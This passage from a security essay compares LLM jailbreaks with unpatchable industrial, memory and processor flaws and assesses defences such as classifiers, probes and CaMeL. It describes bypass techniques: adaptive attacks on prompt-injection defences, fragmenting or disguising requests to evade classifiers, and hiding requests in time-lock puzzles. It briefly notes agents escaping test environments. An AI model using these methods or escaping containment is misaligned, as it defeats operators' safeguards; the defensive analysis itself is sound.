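P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities the bad and good writers would assign to it, and α is the bad writer's share before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. Each sentence also has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

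The theorem needs two more quantities. The bad writer's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two writers must also remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence from the bad writer favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Then for any margin ε, however small, a prompt of

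(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences exists that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. In other words, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its worst part.

The proof works because a prompt is evidence about who is writing. Text that the bad writer is far more likely to produce raises the odds that the bad writer will continue it. Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Meta's Llama models. If log 1/α is 20 and β is 10, the bad writer's initial share is about two in a billion, and each sentence multiplies the bad writer's odds by roughly 22,000.

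| Sentences in the bad writer's style | Odds that the bad writer continues |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 485 million |
| 1 | 1 to 22,000 |
| 2 | Even |
| 3 | 22,000 to 1 |

Because the formula contains the logarithm of α, further training helps little. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would lengthen the prompt needed to elicit it by only about 0.7 of a sentence. A protective system prompt helps in proportion to its length, while generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only a term logarithmic in the number of answers. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could act as a guardrail, but with these numbers the limit would have to be a few sentences, making the model useless for most purposes.

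"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" treats a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved writers, and tests this idea on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the bad writer from a real model, so the researchers trained a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and fed its sentences to the original. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, and its standard protective prompt delayed this by about one. β, which measures how distinguishable the bad writer's text is from the good writer's, was roughly five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the version without safety training. This may mean that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger, although the paper leaves that as a conjecture.

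Anyone can write a model as a mixture of two parts, but the theorem also requires the bad part to stay bad after every prompt and to stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. A model that gives every harmful sentence some tiny probability does not necessarily meet these conditions. The theorem also would not apply if training removed the bad part completely, so that α was exactly zero.

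The theorem also leaves out much of what matters in practice. Its guarantee covers only the model's next sentence, and the experiments measured attitudes such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. A model that adopts a malicious tone may still be unable to write a working exploit. The theorem covers the model alone, with fixed parameters and no classifiers or account bans. Even if some prompt will always bring out the bad behaviour, a developer can block the answer before it reaches the user, although such filters have theoretical limits too.

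### Defences against attackers who adapt

By 2025 researchers had published many defences that appeared to stop nearly every attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that the tests were too easy. Most tests had used a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated method, but a real attacker studies the defence and changes tactics.

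"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defences against attacks that could adapt. The automated methods repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results, and kept and revised the most promising attempts. One used the model's internal calculations, one trained an attacking model by trial and error, and one had a language model rewrite earlier attempts. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

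| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (as low as 1% for fixed attacks) |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% for fixed attacks) |
| Detectors that screen text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
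| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. MELON, one of the defenses, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless task the second time, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. Attacks adapted to MELON beat it by taking effect only in the first run.

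These results show that a near-zero score on a fixed test means very little, but they don't show how secure a commercial model is. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so they gave the attackers ample computing power and sometimes the detector's own confidence score. They mostly tested the defences one at a time. An attacker who tries hundreds of variations on a commercial service may lose the account before finding one that works. All 12 defences let untrusted text reach the calculation that selects an action, so the results are not evidence for or against designs that keep it out.

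Twelve failed defences don't prove that a thirteenth would fail, but research on image recognition offers a discouraging precedent. Williams-King and colleagues note that researchers wrote some 9,000 papers on attacks that fool image-recognition systems with tiny changes to a picture, without finding a satisfactory defence. Those attackers usually had full access to the system, which users of a hosted language model don't, but they also had to keep the picture looking almost unchanged to a human, while a jailbreaker can type anything.

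FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, is more hopeful. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models, and the estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. Since the models are built in broadly the same way, this gap suggests that their security doesn't depend on the underlying flaw alone. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known type of attack that some other developer already defends against. More capable models are not automatically more secure, either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing the leading developers' safeguards, Davies reports only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation).

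FAR.AI is right about weak safeguards, but its argument doesn't extend to eliminating jailbreaks. It tested combinations of popular techniques, deliberately held some attacks back, and warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood its tests, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, report a recent universal jailbreak in it. Developers can choose to make jailbreaking harder, but so far none has made it impossible.

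Making jailbreaks more expensive is still worthwhile. Williams-King and colleagues argue that defenders lose an arms race when new attacks cost far less than new defences, and they expected attackers to keep winning until developers adopted more principled designs. The differences FAR.AI measured suggest that heavy investment can help defenders even without a new design.

### Where models fit among the four causes

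Of the four causes of unpatchability, jailbreak susceptibility most closely matches a weakness in the design. A language model that works exactly as intended still processes instructions and data together, just as a controller that implements Modbus perfectly still accepts commands from anyone. Developers replace models far more often than factories replace controllers, but replacement doesn't help if the new model has the same design. A factory could buy a secure version of Modbus, but nobody has yet shown a general-purpose language model with an equally reliable boundary between instructions and data, or one that refuses every harmful request however the user phrases it.

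Code in read-only memory is a poor comparison for a hosted model. Apple cannot change the start-up code in an iPhone X, but Anthropic or OpenAI can retrain a model, add a classifier or withdraw the service, and the change reaches every user at once. Developers can therefore fix a single jailbreak in days. The limit that Wolf and colleagues describe is more like Rowhammer, because the trigger remains and defenders try to keep anyone from reaching it. But a model's parameters can change, unlike the layout of memory cells, and a different training method might remove the behaviour altogether.

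Some organisations also cannot apply a fix themselves. A company that builds an email assistant on another firm's model cannot retrain that model and has to wait for the developer to fix it. The problem is worse with open-weight models, because the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. Meta can release a safer version of Llama, but anyone who wants the old behaviour can keep the old file.

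## Filters as substitutes for a patch

A filter blocks harmful inputs or outputs between a component and its users. A firewall can protect a factory controller that accepts commands from anyone, and a classifier can do the same for a language model whose safety training users can bypass with prompts. Security standards include tests for whether such a filter is an adequate substitute for a patch. The standards were written for payment systems and industrial equipment, but most of the tests also make sense for a chatbot.

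### What counts as a compensating control

NIST's glossary defines compensating controls as controls that an organisation uses in place of the standard ones and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". Industrial engineers work to IEC 62443, an international family of standards for control systems. Kaniewski and colleagues compared ways to protect old devices, from cable locks to traffic filters, and one of their criteria was how well each measure met requirements drawn from these standards.

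The payment card industry has more explicit tests. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to organisations that handle card data and has an appendix on compensating controls. An organisation may use one only if a legitimate, documented constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. According to WithPCI's *Appendix B Compensating Controls*, which reproduces the appendix, the substitute must then:

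1. meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement;
2. provide a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk that the requirement addresses;
3. go "above and beyond" what the standard already demands;
4. address any additional risk that comes from not meeting the requirement;
5. work now and in the future (it cannot make up for a requirement the organisation missed in the past).

The "above and beyond" test stops an organisation from counting one protection twice. Suppose a company sends administrators' passwords across its network unencrypted. Locking accounts after several wrong guesses can't count as compensation, because the standard already requires it. Lockouts also wouldn't stop an intruder who reads the password as it crosses the network.

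An assessor reviews every compensating control each year. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* explains that the assessor must be independent, so nobody who helped design or implement a control may assess it.

### Virtual patching

One example in the appendix is a vulnerability that attackers can reach over the network and the vendor has not yet fixed. The company may compensate by dividing up its network, letting only the devices that need the vulnerable interface connect to it, and monitoring all traffic sent there. If the monitoring device also discards any traffic that would trigger the flaw, engineers call this a *virtual patch*, which leaves the flaw in the component but keeps the dangerous input from reaching it.

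Suppose the factory's pump controller crashes whenever a message declares a length above 255 bytes. A device in front of the controller can check the declared length and discard every message over the limit. This is much stronger than recognising a particular exploit program, because every exploit for the flaw must declare a length above 255 bytes, whatever else the attacker changes about the message.

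The controller's other flaw, its failure to check who sent a command, has no such condition. An intruder's command to keep the pump running is identical to an engineer's, so the factory's firewall filters by sender instead, which is a weaker test. Kaniewski and colleagues warn that an attacker who eavesdrops on the line can copy the network address of a permitted device and get past the filter. A virtual patch works only if harmful inputs differ from harmless ones in a way that the filter can detect and the attacker can't fake.

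### Rowhammer and the hidden filter

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the machine refreshes every row of cells, usually every 64 milliseconds. Rowhammer repeatedly accesses one row, which makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. This lets a program change data it has no permission to touch.

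*TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) describes how Rowhammer went from a laboratory finding to an industry-wide problem. The first large study tested modules of DDR3, the memory generation then in use, and found about 85% of them vulnerable. Other researchers later used Rowhammer to take over PCs, phones and cloud servers, in some cases from a script on a web page.

Early remedies, such as refreshing the memory twice as often and adding error correction, proved inadequate. For the next generation, DDR4, manufacturers built a filter called Target Row Refresh (TRR) into the chip. It counts accesses and, when one row's count looks suspicious, refreshes the neighbouring rows early. TRR serves as a virtual patch because it lets the accesses through but is meant to undo their effect in time. Manufacturers kept its workings secret and advertised the new memory as free of Rowhammer.

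Frigo and colleagues flipped bits on 13 of 42 recent DDR4 modules despite the filter, including some from each of the three major manufacturers. They had first tried every standard attack without flipping a single bit on any module, which seemed to justify the advertising. They then worked out how the filter operated and designed attacks around its limit. VUSec, a research group in Amsterdam, explains that a chip cannot keep a count for every row because this would take too much extra memory. It tracks only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can use more rows than it can track.

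The underlying weakness had also worsened. With the filter off, some newer chips flipped bits after about 45,000 accesses, compared with about 139,000 for DDR3.

Later attacks worked on more devices. Previously published attacks had all accessed their chosen rows at an even rate, and *BLACKSMITH* (Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues) showed that uneven patterns got past the filter on every DDR4 device tested. DDR5 memory has filters with far fewer blind spots, but *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) got past those too. Its attack, made public in 2025, took full control of a DDR5 computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds.

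| Attack | Memory | Devices with flipped bits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks, tested by Frigo and colleagues | DDR4 | 0 of 42 |
| Attacks designed around the filter, by Frigo and colleagues | DDR4 | 13 of 42 |
| Uneven patterns, by Jattke and colleagues | DDR4 | 40 of 40 |
| Phoenix, by Marazzi and colleagues | DDR5 | 15 of 15 |

All 15 DDR5 devices came from SK Hynix, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, so the last row may not hold for other manufacturers' devices. Tripling the refresh rate stops Phoenix but adds 8.4% overhead.

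The permanent fix for Rowhammer is probably to count accesses to every memory row. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes PRAC, an approved standard that does this and alerts the system when any row's count gets too high. When Google wrote about it, before a May 2026 conference, the DDR5 systems in use did not yet support it.

Rowhammer has a precise trigger, which is too many accesses to a memory row between refreshes. TRR failed because manufacturers used a cheap approximation to detect that trigger, and secrecy only delayed the discovery of what the approximation missed. A perfect score against known attacks was as weak evidence of security for TRR as it was for the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Unlike language-model developers, however, memory manufacturers know what an exact filter would have to count.

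### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data is based on a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what to allow and what to block. The list allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model not trained to refuse writes sample requests and answers for the items on the list. The researchers then translate and reword the samples, recast them as known kinds of jailbreak, and train the filters on the results. If a new threat appears, they can edit the list and train the filters again.

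One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another reads the answer as the model produces it and estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can cut off an answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a classifier-guarded prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to show a success, but it resulted from a bug in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered.

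The prototype refused too many innocent requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version and tested it automatically on types of jailbreak that were not in its training data. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. These two increases are often quoted alongside the 3,000 hours of human attacks, but those attacks were on the prototype.

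A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two ways around the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces through a long prompt, or have the model disguise its answer to look innocent to a classifier that could not see the question. Such tricks also make the model worse at its task. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but only 49% and 32% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attack scores is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that harms the model's performance less.

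Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they then put a less demanding classifier in front of it, which screens everything and passes on only the suspicious tenth. Finally, they replaced that first-stage classifier with a probe, like those of Ye and colleagues, that reads the guarded model's internal numbers. The guarded model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, it needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either alone.

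Paid attackers tested each version with eight forbidden questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to at least six of them with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
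| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computation. It refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests, and some of those refusals are presumably correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the new design.

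The evidence of greater security is weaker than it appears in the table. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different models, and the questions and prizes changed between some tests.

Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but they count a jailbreak as universal only if it gets the system to answer all eight questions. The usual definition requires answers to only most of them, and the one serious jailbreak got at least six. Experts outside the prize programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools.

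### The safety margin for Claude Fable 5

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold set by the developer. If 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, a high threshold might block 90 of them along with 500 innocent requests. A lower threshold might block 99 dangerous requests and 20,000 innocent ones. Refusing 19,500 more innocent requests to stop nine more dangerous ones could be worthwhile if each of the nine might lead to a serious cyberattack.

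Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent. It calls these requests the *safety margin*, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that only slightly lowers the classifier's score for a request may let through something from the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous, but harmful requests still score high enough for the classifier to block them. Anthropic says the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found was of this kind.

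After restoring access to the model, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to do.

| Type of request | Example | What the classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block for now |
| Low-risk, with legitimate uses | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block "a large fraction" |
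| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The classifiers hinder security professionals most. They block requests for help with breaking into a client's systems with permission, which is a normal part of the job. They also block security assessments of industrial control systems, so an engineer who wanted to test the factory's own pump controller would have to use another tool.

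The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report also flags more innocent requests from other programmers during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so the user normally gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic has not published the share of innocent requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so it is hard to judge whether the margin is the right size. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is not a useful estimate, because it comes from classifiers for weapons such as nerve agents, and far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about those than about software flaws.

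### Do classifiers pass the payment industry's tests?

For a language model, the original requirement would be that the model itself never gives dangerous help. No developer knows how to meet it, so the constraint is legitimate.

Classifiers are meant to prevent the same harm as a model that always refused, but they do so only in the areas for which someone has trained them. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, for instance, do not cover fraud, which Anthropic leaves to other classifiers or does not block at all. A model with sound judgement would not need a separate list for each subject.

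Whether a filter provides a similar level of defence to a patch depends on the attacker. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a website will probably fail against a system like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, so the filter stops that attacker about as well as a patch would. A skilled team with automated tools and several weeks may well succeed. A payment company can accept a small chance of failure because the losses from stolen card numbers are limited. The same chance is harder to accept if one success could help someone make a biological weapon.

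More safety training would fail the "above and beyond" test because developers already train their models to refuse, and jailbreaks are the cases where that training fails. Similarly, locking accounts does not make up for unencrypted passwords if account locking is already in place. A classifier passes because it is a separate protection.

Classifiers directly address the risk of jailbreaks, but Anthropic makes its external classifiers by training language models, so an attacker may be able to trick the classifier as well as the model. By contrast, a firewall that protects an unpatchable factory controller does not have the controller's flaw.

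*Now and in the future.* Classifiers differ most from ordinary compensating controls on this requirement. The 2025 design held up against thousands of hours of attacks, but within a year its developers had found two new ways around it, so an annual review would be far too slow. Developers can retrain a classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, but a classifier can pass only if someone keeps looking for new attacks and updating it. Like any compensating control, it also can't undo what has already happened, such as a jailbroken model explaining how to exploit a flaw.

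The rule about independent assessors is also relevant, because Anthropic's staff wrote both studies of Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders also attacked the systems, and Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government testing centres and FAR.AI for testing some versions. Anthropic also reports that CAISI considers Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Outside testing is better than self-assessment alone, although Anthropic still wrote most of the public account.

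### The cryptographers' argument

Even constant updating might not be enough. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that some prompts will always get past a filter that has less computing power than the model it guards. Their main theorem can be put this way:

For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a source of harmful prompts and a language model that obeys them, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The harmful source takes about as long to run as the innocent one.

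The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a calculation that is quick to set and slow to solve. The person setting it multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, then picks a number *r*. The solution is

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who knows only *n* has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in total, and using more computers does not help because each squaring needs the result of the last. The setter can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent:

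*e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and then *s* = *r*^*e* mod *n*

With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times and reaches 16. The setter divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. If *t* were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, but the setter would still need only a few steps.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, producing digits that look random. Language models use random digits to choose among likely next words, so the attacker can use the encrypted digits to generate an innocent-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem. The model in the theorem recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary request for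 a poem.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model and lacks full access to the model's internal workings. Most importantly, it proves only that *some* model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues built theirs for the purpose. Nobody has shown that Claude or ChatGPT would decode a request hidden in the word choices of a poem. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* therefore overstates the theorem.

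Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by using a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. A crude attack based on the same argument already works on real chatbots. Quanta reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues hid forbidden requests in a simple puzzle. The filters on Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could not solve the puzzle, so they let the requests through to the models, which solved it and answered.

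Checking the answer instead of the prompt also has limits, even though a disguised request for a weapon recipe must eventually produce a readable recipe. A second theorem by Ball and colleagues shows that a model could produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The filter fails despite having extra information. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the result and points out that the filter sees both the prompt and the answer, while the definition of harm depends only on the answer.

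But this second theorem assumes that the harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harmful answers are easy to identify. Most of what developers want to block, such as working ransomware, is closer to the easy case. The practical difficulty is that a user can ask for a disguised answer and decode it later, which the exchange classifier tries to catch.

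Reading the model's internal activity is a more promising response. The filters in the main theorem have access only to prompts and whatever they learned in training by querying the model. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues use reads the numbers the model computes as it works. If the model decodes a hidden request, the decoded meaning may appear in those numbers, in which case the probe does not have to do the decoding itself. Ball and colleagues' argument that filters outside the model are not enough supports this approach but does not establish that it will work. The probe missed only about 1.4% of attacks in one test, but that test used a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, and an attacker who knows about the probe could search for prompts that evade it.

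A developer could also give the filter as much computing power as the model. The main theorem would no longer apply, but the filter might cost as much as the model. Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone would then trust the filter more than the model, and why they would not use the filter to answer the questions. One reasonable answer is that judging a request is a narrower task than fulfilling it, so a developer could train and test the filter for that task alone. Even so, developers have a financial reason to use less computing power for filtering. The final system from Cunningham and colleagues sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, because running it on everything would cost far more.

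### Matching a trigger and judging a meaning

A filter can prevent the crash caused by an overlong message by comparing one number with 255. Once written correctly, that rule will work for as long as the controller is in service, whatever an attacker tries. Filtering for Rowhammer requires a count for every row of memory, which takes more resources but is still exact. In both cases, engineers know what triggers the flaw, and the trigger is a physical or numerical fact that an attacker can't reword.

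A rule that limits message length covers even attacks that nobody has thought of. A classifier has no equivalent rule, because it has to judge what a request means, and the same request can take endless forms. A low failure rate therefore describes only the attacks that people have tried so far.

Even a classifier that understood every phrasing would sometimes be wrong, because the same words can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. For example, a consultant and a criminal may both ask for a way into a particular company's network. Anthropic says they differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and neither is reliably visible in the text. The pump controller likewise can't tell whether a command came from an engineer or an intruder, so the factory's firewall checks where the command came from. Similarly, Anthropic expects to block high-risk cybersecurity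 requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

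## Isolation and limits on privilege

Isolation limits what can reach a component and what the component can reach. Unlike a filter, it does not have to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones, so an attack may fail even if nobody recognises it. The tank factory's firewall already provides some isolation by accepting pump commands from only one workstation.

### Zones, conduits and one-way links

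The IEC 62443 standards divide a plant into *zones*, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and *conduits*, which are the controlled connections between them. An engineer at the factory might apply the idea in four steps:

1. Put the office computers in one zone, the pump controller and its workstation in another, and the safety equipment in a third.
2. List the traffic the business needs between zones. Managers want production figures, for example, but nobody in the office needs to operate the pump.
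3. Give each conduit an *allow-list* of permitted senders, recipients and types of message, and discard everything else.
4. Where information only has to leave a zone, use a one-way link.

An allow-list is safer than a list of forbidden traffic because its mistakes are easier to notice. A manager will complain if the engineer forgets to permit the production figures, but if the engineer forgets to forbid something dangerous, probably nobody will notice until an attacker uses it.

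A one-way link, or *data diode*, typically has a light transmitter on the control side and a receiver on the office side. The office side has no transmitter, so nothing can travel back, whatever software flaw an attacker finds. The office also cannot confirm that it received the data, and engineers cannot use the link to repair the controller from home.

Stouffer and colleagues treat safety systems as a separate kind of industrial equipment. Each has its own sensors and controller, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. In the factory, a second level sensor near the rim of the tank could cut power to the pump even while the main controller is signaling it to keep running. The safety system responds the same way whether the cause was an attacker, a software bug or an operator's typing mistake.

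### Spectre and site isolation

Browser makers used isolation to defend against Spectre, a processor vulnerability that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Spectre exploits a shortcut in nearly all modern processors. When a program checks whether a position is inside a list, the processor may have to wait for the answer, so it guesses and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched in the meantime stays in the *cache*, a small, fast memory close to the processor.

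An attacker can use this to read secrets. Suppose the processor guesses wrongly and reads a secret byte beyond the end of the list. The next instructions use the byte to choose which of 256 memory locations to fetch, one for each possible value. The processor then discards the byte, but the chosen location stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each location, and the fastest read reveals the byte.

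This was a serious problem for browsers, which run code from any website a person visits. In 2018 a browser often ran several sites in the same *process*, a running program with its own area of memory. An advertisement on a webmail page could in principle have read the mail. Browser makers first made the clocks available to web pages less precise, but attackers can get around this by repeating a measurement many times or building their own clock.

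Google's more lasting answer was *site isolation*, which gives each site its own process in Chrome, so the browser does not have to work out which pages are malicious. A malicious page may still be able to read the memory of its own process, but that memory should contain little that belongs to other sites.

Google turned on site isolation for almost all desktop Chrome users in mid-2018 and estimated that it increased memory use by 10–13%. Phones have less memory, so Chrome on Android initially isolated only sites where people log in, and only on phones with enough memory. Firefox introduced its own version in 2021.

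The protection depends on where the browser draws the boundary. Chrome generally treats all addresses under one registered domain as a single site, so a university's login page and a student's home page could share a process. In 2021 an attack called Spook.js showed that one such page could steal data from another.

### How industrial isolation has failed

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had an *air gap*, meaning that no network connected its control equipment to the internet. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, crossed the gap by spreading through USB drives and infected project files until it reached computers that engineers used to program Siemens controllers. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges to damage them, and hid its code from engineers who inspected the controllers. Controllers need new programs, and the defenders had overlooked that the people who brought those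 programs in could also bring in a worm.

In 2017 attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware now known as Triton. They took over a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers and tried to load their own code. A physical key on the controllers should have prevented this, but someone had left it in the programming position. The controllers then detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. The plant's operators had assumed the safety system would keep working if attackers took over everything else. The controllers were separate machines, but an intruder on the plant's network could reach the workstation that programmed them.

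On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large heat and power plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national response teams, explains how the attackers got past the farms' internal boundaries. Many farms had divided their networks into segments, but a single device at each farm served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. The device was reachable from the internet and did not require a second login factor. Anyone with administrator rights on it could open every segment behind it. The attackers cut the farms' communication with grid operators, but the farms continued to generate electricity.

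CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a less obvious route into a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people:

1. From a wind farm's firewall, the attackers logged in to a mobile router that the farm used to communicate with its grid operator.
2. The router gave them access to a private mobile network that the grid operator managed.
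3. That network let any device contact any other. The attackers scanned it and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password.
4. The controller was also connected to the plant's internal control network. Through it the attackers stopped other controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

Staff restored the plant quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. For isolation, the grid operator required control traffic to pass through a serial cable using a particular protocol, but it had no rule about the router's administration page. At this farm, a second cable connected that page to the network behind the compromised firewall.

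The mistake was to assume that every device on a private network could be trusted. CERT Polska found that the same configuration is common in Poland, and advises plants that do not control such a network to trust it no more than they would trust the internet.

All three attacks used a connection that someone needed for legitimate work. This is a bigger problem for AI agents, because an agent's job is often to read outside material and act on it. Isolation may also have to contain the agent itself, since some AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026.

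### Lowering a model's privileges

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a stranger who writes to the owner of an email assistant has no right to search the mailbox or send mail in the owner's name, so the model should not be able to do either while reading the stranger's message. The rule treats the model as a confusable deputy and removes the privileges it could misuse, so nobody has to detect the attack.

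Applied literally, the rule would also stop much of the assistant's normal work. The airline that sent the user's itinerary has no right to send mail in the user's name either, so after reading the itinerary, the assistant could show the flight number on the screen but could not forward it to the user's partner. A more useful design would have one model read outside text and another decide what to do.

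### How CaMeL works

Willison proposed the *dual LLM* pattern in 2023. In this design, a privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, identified a weakness in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Malicious text in the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but it can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The assistant then follows the plan as written and sends the document to the attacker.

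Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the process, which has five steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
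3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels, so the address carries the label of the meeting notes.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the labels and allows the action, refuses it or asks the user.

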